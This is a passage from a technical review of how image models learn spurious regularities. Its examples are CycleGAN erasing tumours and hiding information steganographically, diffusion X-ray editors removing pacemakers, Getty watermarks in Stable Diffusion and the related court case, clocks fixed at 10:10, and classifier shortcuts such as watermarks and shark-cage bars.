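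They used 1,700 slices from a set of synthetic brain scans, half of them with tumours, and trained networks to turn one type of scan (Flair) into another (T1). For CycleGAN, they kept the Flair collection at half healthy and half tumour, and varied the share of tumours in the T1 collection from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They did the same with two methods that learn from matching pairs, which made 33 models in all. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the source scan alongside its translation, and the other had no discriminator and minimised the average pixel error.

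A separate classifier then checked the translations of 300 new scans for tumours. If the translations had been accurate, the share with tumours would have been the same for all 11 versions of each method. With CycleGAN, that share rose as tumours became more common in the T1 collection. When tumours were rarest in the collection, CycleGAN removed them from the scans of sick patients, and when they were most common, it added them to scans of healthy brains.

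The conditional GAN's diagnoses were steadier, though its pixel error varied with the training mix. The method without a discriminator was the most consistent, failing badly only when it had to translate a tumour after training on none. It could still translate healthy brains after training on tumour scans alone, probably because every tumour scan also contains healthy tissue.

The classifier was right only 80% of the time, but the same classifier evaluated all 33 models, so its mistakes are unlikely to have produced the trend. It also missed some of the damage. In several scans that it labelled correctly throughout, the tumour visibly grew as the training share rose.

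The comparison between methods doesn't show how much of CycleGAN's error came from its objective and how much from its mismatched collections. CycleGAN had to match a T1 collection whose tumour share differed from that of its source scans. For the paired methods the shares were always equal, because each T1 scan came with its own Flair scan. In practice the two possible causes occur together, since the main appeal of CycleGAN is that the collections need not match.

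Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated scans directly unless they have some way to verify the translation. They did not object to using such scans as extra training data for other models.

### Why erasing a tumour lowers the loss

Suppose half the source scans show a tumour and none of the target scans do. If a translator faithfully keeps every tumour, an ideal discriminator that judges whole scans gives its tumour pictures a score of 0, because the target collection has none, and its healthy pictures a score of 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. With the squared-error version of the loss, the generator's loss for each picture is (D − 1)², where D is the score. This is 1 for a tumour picture and 0.11 for a healthy one, or 0.56 on average. If the translator erases every tumour, its output matches the target collection exactly, so every picture scores 0.5 and the average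 loss is 0.25.

The cycle loss penalises erasing a tumour if F can't restore it, but the penalty is small because the loss measures only the average pixel error. Suppose a tumour covers 4% of the picture and differs from healthy tissue by 0.5 on the network's brightness scale. If F draws healthy tissue in its place, the average error per pixel is 0.02 on tumour scans and 0.01 over all scans. Multiplied by λ = 10, this adds 0.10 to the total loss.

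| Translator | Adversarial loss | Cycle loss × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tumours | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Erases tumours | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Erases tumours but leaves a hidden trace | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even without a hidden trace, erasing the tumour in this example gives a lower loss than keeping it, unless the tumour covers more than about 12% of the picture. CycleGAN's actual discriminators classify patches of the picture, so a small tumour would also contribute less to the adversarial loss. The figures therefore illustrate only the direction of the effect.

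The other half of the cycle loss makes the problem worse. F has to turn healthy T1 scans into a collection in which half the brains have tumours, so it has to add tumours to some of them. G then has to recover the healthy originals, which it can only do by removing the tumours. Cycle consistency can therefore train G to remove tumours, although it was meant to prevent this.

### Information hidden in the picture

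The last row of the table is possible because a translated picture can contain information that people can't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, discovered this in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 maps. One photo showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map the network made from it, but the dots reappeared in place when the second generator turned the map back into a photo.

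When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, they found a fine texture in areas that had looked blank. Real maps did not have this texture. They then added random noise to the map to see what would disrupt the reconstruction of the photo. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photo almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards faint detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photo was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible map.

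The code was surprisingly orderly. Chu and colleagues added a tree to a photo of a field at one spot, then at another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photo had both trees. For almost any map, they could also find an invisible change that made the second generator draw a photo of their choice. The necessary change shrank during training, which suggests that the second generator was becoming more sensitive to such signals.

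The round trip can succeed only if some information is hidden. Many photos correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. Similarly, in the invented horse example, 20% of the photos had dry ground to begin with and G dried out the ground in another 50%, so the visible ground doesn't indicate which ones F should turn green again.

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where the network could store the extra information openly. That would reduce the need for the hidden texture, but it would not keep a tumour in the visible scan. The extra channel could make it easier to restore an erased tumour when the scan is translated back.

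Cohen and colleagues mention hidden information as a possible reason why cycle consistency fails, but they did not look for it in their brain scans. They could have tested for it by adding faint noise to a translated scan before translating it back. If an erased tumour reappeared only when no noise was added, the translated scan probably contained hidden information about the tumour.

### Pacemakers and drains in edited X-rays

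Newer medical systems mostly use diffusion models, often to edit a scan to show how the patient would look with or without a disease. Features that accompany a disease without being part of it complicate such edits. *MaskMedPaint* (2024) lists chest drains and metal artifacts in X-rays, and the ink marks and rulers that appear more often in photos of melanoma than of harmless skin lesions. It proposes repainting selected parts of the image with a diffusion model to weaken the link between such features and the disease.

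*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) contains a clear case of entanglement. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, with captions built from each picture's disease labels. They then edited X-rays by changing the captions. When they removed an enlarged heart, the patient's pacemaker disappeared too, while tubes and heart-monitoring stickers stayed. When they removed fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) from an X-ray that also showed an enlarged heart, the pacemaker stayed.

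Doctors sometimes treat an enlarged heart with a pacemaker, so the link between the two is real, but editing the disease out of a scan should leave the device in place. CheXpert has a single label for all support devices, so the captions never identified pacemakers separately. The model had to learn from the pictures alone which devices go with which disease. The evidence is a few examples, and Kumar and colleagues did not count how often the pacemaker vanished.

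The model could also remove devices on request, though in one case the patient looked more female afterward. It failed to reproduce the small text in the corners of X-rays. When Kumar and colleagues added edited X-rays to a classifier's training set, its accuracy on pleural effusion rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The test X-rays came from the same collection, where devices and disease still occurred together, so the gain doesn't prove that the classifier had stopped relying on the devices.

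*DeCoDEx* (2024) describes a more controlled test. Its developers put a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre of some X-rays as an artificial spurious regularity. An ordinary diffusion editor, steered by a disease classifier, mostly changed the dot instead of the disease. The developers then added a second network that detects the dot, or a real medical device, and used its signal to steer the edit away from that object. With this addition, the edits changed the diseased area. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, also report edits precise enough to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

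Someone has to know about a dot or a pacemaker before training a detector for it. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, instead limits changes to a whole list of other findings. An ordinary editor adjusts the picture in whatever direction raises a classifier's score for pleural effusion. Zhou subtracts a term for each of 14 other findings, including support devices, so that the direction becomes

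∇ℓ_eff − λ Σ w_k · sgn(v_k(x) − v_k(x⁰)) · ∇ℓ_k

Here ℓ_eff and ℓ_k are the classifier's raw scores for effusion and for finding k, and ∇ gives the direction in which a score rises fastest. sgn is +1 if the probability v_k of finding k is higher than it was for the original X-ray x⁰ and −1 if it is lower, so the term always counteracts the change. The weights w_k make some findings count more than others.

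In tests on 240 X-rays, the effusion score rose almost as steadily as before, and the median change in the other findings fell from 0.46 to 0.20. Removing the limit on lung oedema, which often accompanies effusion, raised the median by 0.17, while removing the one on fractures raised it by only 0.01. The unwanted changes therefore seem to reflect which findings tend to occur together in the data.

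These figures need caution because the classifier that measured the changes had also guided the edits. Some reported changes for other editors are also as high as 1.55, although by Zhou's definition they can't exceed 1. Two trainee radiologists provided a more independent check by sorting edited X-rays by severity. Their order agreed better with the intended one for the constrained editor (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.47), but the confidence intervals overlap.

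Zhou also points out that the right result depends on the purpose. Fluid around the lungs often occurs with other changes in the lungs and heart, so an editor meant to simulate a sicker patient should perhaps change them all. An editor used to test whether a classifier responds to the fluid itself should change only the fluid.

Masks, used earlier on the horse pictures, are also used to edit chest X-rays. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) combines the original X-ray with the edited one, both while the diffusion model is generating the image and in the finished picture. Its edits met the validity criteria on 93.5% of 2,400 requests, and combining only the finished pictures lowered this by just 1.7 percentage points. A mask can protect a pacemaker near the collarbone during an edit at the base of the lung, but it helps less with a chest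 drain, which lies in the fluid that the edit is supposed to remove.

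## Stock-photo marks and clock hands in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model starts from random noise and a written prompt, whereas an X-ray editor starts from a real scan that determines most of the result. Whatever the prompt leaves open therefore depends on what the model learned from its training pictures. A phrase in the prompt can introduce a spurious regularity that nobody asked for, such as a stock-photo agency's watermark. A request can also conflict with a regularity, as when someone asks for a clock at 2:35 and gets one at 10:10, the time common in watch advertisements.

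### Getty's marks in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a photo agency, puts a translucent grey banner with its name on its website's preview pictures, and its sister site iStock does the same. In 2023 Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because the model drew versions of both marks. The judgment of the High Court in London, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), sets out the evidence and quotes many of Stability's internal messages.

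Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web pictures with their accompanying text. Stability admitted that one part, LAION-2B-en, contains about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures, or roughly half a percent. This figure doesn't measure how many pictures carry a watermark, because paying customers get copies without one, while other people repost watermarked previews on sites such as Pinterest.

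Some users got watermarks with ordinary prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 put a Getty mark on a "photo of two girls hugging", and a user who asked for a Japanese temple garden saw something like the grey stamp on half of the pictures. The iStock mark appeared most readily with the words "vector art". In September 2022 someone warned Stability that version 1.4 drew it "very frequently" for any prompt with that phrase. Another user's prompt produced it in well over half of the pictures. Before the first release, a Stability employee had noticed marks on about one in 20 to 25 architectural renderings.

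For the trial, Getty's side looked for prompts that would produce marks. They used captions from Getty's website, versions of those captions reworded by ChatGPT, and their own prompts with phrases such as "news photo". The table combines their results with Smith's findings about ordinary users.

| Version | Released | Marked pictures from Getty's tests | Marks that ordinary users had probably met |
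|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | August 2022 | 57 | Getty and iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | 38 | Getty only |
| XL 1.0 | July 2023 | 1 | None |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | 3 | None |

The picture counts are examples and don't measure how often marks appear. For the last two versions, 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce marks yielded none, and the four marked pictures came from separate tests. Three of the four prompts used a Getty caption or a rewording of one, and the fourth contained the words "Getty Images stock photo".

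Stability instead took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of early users' prompts and generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions, including 1.4 and 2.1. None of the pictures had a mark, but with only 1,000 prompts, the true rate for such requests could still be as high as about 0.3%. The experts for both sides agreed that these prompts probably gave too low an estimate, since the collection leaned towards artists, and that Getty's prompts gave an estimate that was too high.

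In a second test, Stability used 525 prompts that people had typed into Getty's own image generator and that matched Getty captions. It made about 2,100 pictures with each of the same four versions, and only one picture had anything like a mark. Using the words of a Getty caption was therefore not enough by itself to produce a mark. The captions that had produced marks for Getty were long news captions with names, dates and places, whereas nearly half of the matching prompts had fewer than ten words, which may explain the difference.

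A much better count was possible, because Stability had kept more than 243 million pictures made by users of its DreamStudio website. Even a random sample of these would have shown roughly how often ordinary users got marks. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the pictures would take 472 hours, and Getty did not pursue the matter, so there is no such count, just as there is none for the cats and churches.

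### How guidance can strengthen a link

Part of the reason a phrase such as "vector art" has so strong an effect may be classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. During training, developers leave out the caption some of the time, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a caption c and without one. When the system draws a picture, it calculates both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

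ε̂ = ε(x) + w(ε(x, c) − ε(x))

Here ε is the noise that the network predicts in the unfinished picture x, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the system simply uses the prediction with the caption. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. In the ideal case, the finished pictures follow the distribution

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) p(x|c)^w

where p(x) is the probability of a picture in the whole collection and p(x|c) its probability among pictures with that caption. The right-hand side equals p(x|c) multiplied by (p(x|c) / p(x))^(w−1). When w is above 1, guidance therefore favours pictures that are more typical of the caption than of the collection as a whole.

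Suppose that a feature appears in 80% of the pictures whose captions contain a certain word, but in only 20% of all pictures. The odds of the feature are 4 to 1 with the word and 1 to 4 overall. If the word makes no other difference to the pictures, the odds after guidance at w = 3 are

4³ × (1/4)⁻² = 64 × 16 = 1,024 to 1

The feature now appears in 99.9% of the pictures, although the training captions would justify only 80%. At w = 2, it appears in 98.5%.

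A rare mark can become common in the same way. In an invented example, iStock's mark is on 2% of all flat drawings but on 10% of those captioned "vector art", because stock sites use the phrase more than other sites do. At w = 3, about 77% of the generated drawings would have the mark. Guidance can also make a mark rarer. A user who added "trending on ArtStation" to a "vector art" prompt got only one picture with the iStock logo. Artists show their own work on ArtStation, so its name probably appears mostly with unmarked pictures.

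Real samplers only approximate the formula. They apply guidance to noisy pictures at every step, and adding noise to a distribution before raising it to a power gives a different result from adding it afterwards. The network's two predictions also contain errors. The general tendency still appears in practice, as Roos and colleagues found when stronger guidance made majority groups more common in several models.

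### A learned mark or a memorised picture

The experts at the trial explained why a Getty mark on a generated picture usually isn't evidence that the model stored one of Getty's photos. If the mark had appeared on only one training photo, repeated many times, the model would have memorised the whole photo along with the mark. To draw the mark on new scenes, it probably had to be trained on many different marked pictures with different captions. One user got an iStock mark on a picture of a factory with carbon-capture equipment in an optimistic "solarpunk" style, which is unlikely to be a copy of any single stock drawing.

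The difference follows from how training works. Each update to the network combines the changes that would reduce the error on each picture in a small batch. The changes that would help the network reproduce the details of one photo don't help with the other pictures in the batch, and the photo doesn't come up again until the next pass through the data. The changes that would help it reproduce a watermark are similar for every picture that has the mark, so they accumulate.

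Models can also learn to reproduce whole photos that occur often enough in their training data. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Gowthami Somepalli and others gave Stable Diffusion thousands of captions from its training data, and about 1.9% of the results closely resembled some training picture, at least in part. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others looked for nearly exact copies of whole pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for clusters of almost identical results. By their strictest automatic test, they recovered 94 training pictures, or about 0.03% of those they tried. The first rate is much higher mainly because Somepalli's team also counted copied backgrounds and objects.

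A simple way to tell a memorised photo from a learned mark is to run the same prompt many times from different noise. A memorised photo produces a cluster of images with the same composition, whereas a learned mark appears on a different scene each time.

According to the experts, the photos that Carlini and others recovered had between about 200 and 3,000 duplicates in the training data. The experts could not say whether a stock-photo mark needs as many repetitions. They thought a prompt that reproduces a mark would be harder to find than one that reproduces a memorised photo, because the photo has its own caption and the mark has appeared with many.

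Stability's expert also pointed out that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 gigabytes. That is less than one byte per picture, so the model can't have stored them all. But it could have stored a few thousand, and the experts agreed that a network can both learn general patterns and memorise individual pictures.

Newer research supports the emphasis on duplicates. Wang, Finn and Liu found that a larger training set delays copying, but a photo that appears thousands of times gets far more training than the rest. Work by Kowalczuk and colleagues on supposedly deleted pictures shows that tests can also underestimate what a model has memorised.

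### What the court decided

During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The two main questions left were whether the marks infringed Getty's trade marks, and whether the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photos and Stability had brought it into the country.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Smith found that iStock marks generated by the first versions and a Getty mark generated by version 2.1 infringed, but called the findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on a few specific pictures in which the mark was clear enough to confuse people. Smith could not extend them to every mark the same versions had generated, because many were badly distorted, which makes infringement less likely.

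Getty lost on copyright. Smith held that something intangible, such as a set of model weights, can be an "article" under the law, but that a model that neither stores nor reproduces the photos isn't an infringing copy of them. Getty had not argued that the weights contained any of its photos, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one, so the court did not have to decide whether a model that had memorised photos would be an infringing copy.

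According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Smith let Getty appeal on copyright in December 2025 but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, explains Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* still called the appeal "current" on 23 November 2026, so the court had apparently not ruled by then.

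### Shutterstock marks in generated video

The problem was worse in early text-to-video models. In March 2023 researchers at Alibaba released a model on the company's ModelScope site, and many of the clips it generated had a recognisable Shutterstock mark across the middle. Its training data included WebVid, about ten million watermarked preview clips from Shutterstock.

Most of Stable Diffusion's training pictures had no Getty mark, so the model had plenty of examples of the same subjects without one. WebVid contains hardly any unmarked clips, so a model that learns motion from it has little opportunity to learn what a moving scene looks like without the mark, even if it has also trained on clean still pictures. This may also make the mark hard to remove afterwards, just as chairs were hard to remove from conference rooms in Bau and colleagues' work.

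*AnimateDiff* (2023), by Yuwei Guo and others, describes a way to use watermarked clips. The researchers started with a finished image model and trained a small add-on to imitate still frames from WebVid, marks included. With the add-on in place, they trained new layers to handle motion. When they generated videos, they kept the motion layers and weakened or removed the add-on. In their examples, the marks faded as they turned it down, but they don't report how often any remained.

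### Clocks at ten past ten

Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, with the hands placed symmetrically around the maker's name. A generated watch that shows 10:10 is therefore to be expected when the prompt doesn't mention a time, but it is an error when the prompt asks for a different one.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports what four models drew when the requested time varied. The table gives the share of readable clocks that showed 10:10, the most common time for all four.

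| Model | Share at 10:10 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.7% |
| FLUX.1 | 26.2% |
| FLUX.2 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 47.0% |

A clock face can show 720 times to the nearest minute, so if all were equally common, 10:10 would appear on 0.14% of clocks. The figure for Nano Banana, Google's image model, comes from only 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for each of the others, and could be off by about 10 percentage points. FLUX.2 drew 10:10 nearly twice as often as its predecessor, FLUX.1, so better image quality doesn't necessarily weaken the link between clocks and 10:10.

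A larger comparison appeared in October. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) covers 52 models on Magnific, a platform that offers image generators from many companies. Every picture had to contain three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. In the other conditions, they had to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. These are the results for the 20 models that were current:

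| How the prompt gave the times | Pictures with all three clocks right |
|---|---|
| In digits | 34% |
| As a description of where the hands point | 30% |
| As a description, with a drawing of the dial | 75% |

The test is strict because a picture fails if any of its three clocks is wrong. If errors on the three clocks were independent, a model that got each clock right 70% of the time would score 34%. But the errors are probably linked, since a model often draws all the clocks in a picture alike. The model MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or described the hands, but it got every clock right when it was given the drawing.

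Describing the hands did not help, so the difficulty isn't just in converting "2:35" into angles. The drawing shows the model the angles, so it only has to copy them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over digits is 28 to 45 percentage points, and hardly any pictures made with the drawing had all three clocks at 10:10.

The ideal formula suggests that guidance should weaken the bias toward 10:10 when the prompt gives another time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of clock pictures show 10:10 and 0.1% show 2:35. The word "clock" makes all clock pictures more probable by the same factor, so guidance on that word alone leaves their proportions unchanged. If adding "2:35" to the prompt raises the share of clocks at 2:35 to 1%, guidance at w = 3 would raise it further, to about 51%. Even a weak link between the digits and the hands should therefore produce many correct clocks.

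So many clocks stay at 10:10 that either the digits in the prompt seem to barely change the network's prediction, or real sampling seems to depart far from the formula. The first possibility is easy to explain, because shops name the watch and perhaps its colour in a caption but have no reason to mention the time on the dial. Few training examples therefore connect a written time with a position of the hands, and most clocks captioned with a time may also show 10:10.

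We can't tell from these tests whether the models exaggerate advertisers' habit of setting clocks to 10:10 or copy it in proportion. For prompts that don't give a time, that depends on what share of the clocks in the training pictures show 10:10. Clocks on stations and church towers show whatever time it was when someone took the photo.

### Wine glasses filled to the brim

Early in 2025 many people noticed that ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 at the time, could not draw a wine glass filled to the brim. It drew an ordinary serving however they worded the request. Photographs of wine nearly always show the glass a third to half full, and their captions may well call it "a full glass of wine". If so, the captions teach the model the wrong meaning of "full", whereas captions of clocks just leave out the time.

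OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a new generator in March 2025, and users soon posted pictures it had made of glasses filled to the brim. These individual pictures show that the failure isn't universal, but they don't show how often newer models succeed. The improvement could have come from a different design, from better captions, or from pictures of full glasses that developers added to the training data because the example had become famous.

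A glass filled to the brim is also easier for a model to learn than a clock. The model needs to learn only one unusual state, and photos of full beer glasses, cups and buckets show what a liquid looks like at the rim. A clock can show hundreds of times, and the position of the hour hand must match that of the minute hand. At 2:35, for example, the hour hand should be more than halfway from 2 to 3. Adding a few photos of one unusual time would not teach a model the others.

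### What reduced the errors

The remedies for marks and clocks range from cleaning the training data to changing the prompt. Only some have numbers behind them.

| Remedy | Used on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out pictures more than 50% likely to have a watermark | Stable Diffusion 1.2 | Marks still appeared |
| Clean the data further and retrain | Stable Diffusion XL | Marks on about every second picture before; none in the 2,600 attempts on XL and 1.6 |
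| Negative prompt | Marks in versions 1 and 2 | Users' reports conflict |
| Give the time in digits | 20 current models | All clocks right in 34% of pictures |
| Add a drawing of the dial | The same 20 models | All clocks right in 75% of pictures |

Version 1.2 used a filter but continued from version 1.1, which had apparently trained without one, so the network may have learned the marks before the filter removed most of them. Late filtering can't be the full explanation, though, because Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch, probably with a filter, and it still drew Getty marks. The experts agreed that even the best filter misses some pictures. A filter that caught 99% of 12.3 million marked pictures would leave 123,000, far more than the number of duplicates that can make a model memorise a photo.

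In Getty's tests, version 2.0 still drew Getty marks but not iStock marks. It had new training data and a different network for processing prompts, so the filter may not be why the iStock marks were absent.

Cleaning worked better for Stable Diffusion XL. In February 2023 one of Stability's engineers wrote that half of the training data had some kind of watermark. In March a colleague compared two unreleased versions. The older one drew a watermark "every other generation", and the colleague had not yet seen one from the newer. The team was then removing watermarked pictures from the data, and one member suggested resuming training from an earlier state of the network with the cleaned data. The comparison was informal, and other things may have changed between the two versions. But Getty's lawyers, who had a strong motive to find watermarks, later found almost none, so the improvement must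 have been large.

The cleaning may have had a side effect. During the same weeks, one of the unreleased models kept adding furniture that nobody had asked for. A team member thought this was "somehow related to the 'watermark killer'", which Smith took to be a filter or another tool against watermarks. Nobody explained the connection, and the newer version did not seem to have the problem.

Another approach is to keep the marked pictures and label them. The engineer who gave the figure of one half was discussing models trained without "watermark conditioning", which presumably means telling the network which training pictures have marks so that users can request pictures without them. The engineer's message includes no result for a model trained this way.

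Detailed captions help a model learn a feature only if they mention that feature correctly. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another model, which made it better at following prompts, but it still could not draw full wine glasses. For clocks, the captioning model would have to read the time on the dial, and there would also have to be enough pictures of clocks showing times other than 10:10.

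Users can't retrain a model, but many systems let them enter a negative prompt, a list of things they don't want. The system then uses its prediction for the negative prompt n in place of the one without a caption, so the ideal distribution becomes

p(x|n)^(1−w) p(x|c)^w

In the earlier "vector art" example, guidance raised the share of marked drawings from 10% to 77%. The negative prompt "watermark" lowers that share to 0.14% if half of the drawings captioned "watermark" have a mark. If only the usual 2% of them do, because captions hardly ever use the word for a visible mark, the share stays at 77%.

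Agencies write captions to describe the photo for buyers, so few would mention the watermark across it. This could explain why users disagreed about whether negative prompts work. One wrote that the negative prompt "watermark" or "text" usually removed the marks, another still got "awful lots" of them, and the person with the temple garden found that "text" left a faint version of the watermark.

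## Classifier shortcuts exposed by generated images

A generator that has learned a watermark draws it visibly in its pictures, but a classifier produces only a label, so the same mistake is harder to notice. One way to find it is to have an automatic procedure change an image's pixels until the classifier gives a chosen label with high confidence, and then have people look at the resulting picture.

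### Dumbbells with arms attached

Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published some early pictures of this kind in *Inceptionism* (June 2015). They started with random noise and changed it little by little to raise a trained network's score for one class, such as "banana". This did not work well until they added a constraint that the picture should resemble natural images in simple ways, such as how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. For "dumbbell", the procedure produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

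Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that every dumbbell in the training photos may have had an arm holding it. They gave no count of the photos and did not report whether the network could recognise a dumbbell shown without an arm.

That second test matters because the procedure adds anything that raises the score even slightly. Suppose a simple classifier gives 5 points for a dumbbell and 1 for an arm, and labels a picture "dumbbell" at 3 points or more. The highest-scoring picture contains both, but the classifier also recognises dumbbells without arms. If the points were swapped, the highest-scoring picture would look the same, but the classifier would miss dumbbells without arms and mistake bare arms for dumbbells. Only this second classifier has learned a shortcut. The Google pictures show that arms raised the score, but not which kind of classifier produced them.

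### From a bell pepper to a granny smith

A more controlled method starts with a real photo and limits how much of it may change. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, looked for the picture x that solves

maximise log p(k|x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original photo, k is the target label, and ε is the limit on how much the photo can change. The distance ‖x − x₀‖ₚ is calculated by raising the size of the change at each pixel to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The solution is called a visual counterfactual because it shows how the photo would have to differ for the classifier to assign a different label.

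The choice of p determines how the procedure divides the total allowed change among pixels. Let wᵢ be the rate at which the classifier's confidence rises as pixel i changes. If these rates stayed constant, the best change to each pixel would be proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), until the pixel reached its minimum or maximum value. With p = 2, a pixel with three times the influence of another changes three times as much, and with p = 1.5 it changes nine times as much. As p approaches 1, nearly all the change is concentrated in a few pixels. Boreiko and colleagues found that p = 2 altered the whole background and p = 1 produced isolated dots in unnatural colours, so they used 1.5. Because the rates do not stay constant, the procedure recalculates them 75 times and moves only part of the way each time.

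This method fails with ordinary classifiers because changes too small for a person to notice can make them assign almost any label with high confidence. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used a classifier with adversarial training, in which the training pictures include some altered to make it misclassify them. The counterfactuals produced with this classifier contain recognisable objects, but it correctly labels only 57.5% of ordinary test photos, compared with 76.0% for a standard network of the same design.

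When the target was "granny smith", a kind of green apple, text-like marks kept appearing. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered photo of a bell pepper a granny smith with 94% confidence. Almost none of the training photos for that class contained ordinary text, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. They found them on 90 of the 1,300 photos, 53 of them from iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarks, but this was apparently the only one with so many of a single type.

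To test the explanation, they added an imitation of the iStockphoto mark to the test photos. The classifier then labelled the bell pepper a granny smith with 65% confidence. The table shows the effect on three classifiers. The numbers of photos wrongly labelled granny smith were calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with a test set of 30 photos for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

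| Classifier | Accuracy without mark | Accuracy with mark | False granny smiths without mark | False granny smiths with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 14 | 27 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 3 | 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 3 | 13 |

The mark caused about 4,100 additional errors in the standard ResNet-50, but only 19 of them were images misclassified as granny smith. Many of the others probably went to classes such as bow, safety pin and reel, because the mark contains lines typical of those objects. Still, 4,100 errors spread evenly over 1,000 classes would add only about 4 to each, so the mark biases the model towards granny smith. The excess is clearer for EfficientNet-B7, which misclassified 10 additional images as granny smith where an even spread would give fewer than one.

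The bell pepper is therefore an extreme case. The mark pushes pictures towards "granny smith", but it changes the predicted label of very few. The classifiers can also recognise the apples without it. The standard ResNet-50 got 28 of the 30 right before anyone added a mark, and most of those photos presumably had none of their own.

EfficientNet-B7 learned from both ImageNet's labels and JFT-300M, a much larger private collection. Boreiko and colleagues take its errors as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same marks, but ImageNet's labels alone could explain the errors.

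### Cage bars for a white shark

Starting from a photo of a coral reef, the same method drew a shark when the target was "tiger shark" but only a grid of bars when the target was "white shark". Many of the training photos of white sharks showed parts of the cage that protected the photographer. Another counterfactual linked human features with the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed holding.

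A generator trained on the same shark photos would have to draw water in nearly every picture and bars in some. The counterfactual adds bars but no extra water because a classifier's scores compare classes. Water is equally common around tiger sharks, so more of it would not favour "white shark". A counterfactual therefore shows what separates one class from the others and can leave out most of what the class looks like.

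It also shows only one of the changes that could produce a label. If adding the bars is the easiest way to reach "white shark", the procedure will draw bars, even if the classifier would also respond to a white shark's fin. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends making several counterfactuals for each photo, each changing a single concept, so that together they cover all the features a classifier uses.

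The result is also limited to one classifier. *Spurious ImageNet* is a collection of photos that show a misleading cue without the object itself, such as red flowers without a hummingbird. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained network labelled 93% of the collection's hummingbird-free photos "hummingbird". Two standard versions of ResNet-50 did so for 60% and 37%, and a transformer for 33%. The collection's cues were found using an adversarially trained network, so the high rate for that type of network is expected. But the lower rates for the others mean that a cue found in such a network may matter much less in the networks people actually use.

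MaungMaung and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion on six photos that had fooled all four classifiers, and used it to generate new ones. The classifiers labelled between 60% and 100% of these pictures as hummingbirds. Recolouring a red flower changed its label, so colour mattered. A red bird feeder was also labelled a hummingbird, but a backpack in the flower's colours and style was not, which suggests that the cue was not simply the colour red. The classifiers also had to choose from ImageNet's classes, which include hardly any flowers. "Hummingbird" may therefore have been the least bad label available, which is a milder fault than failing to recognise a bird in plain view.

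### Text markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

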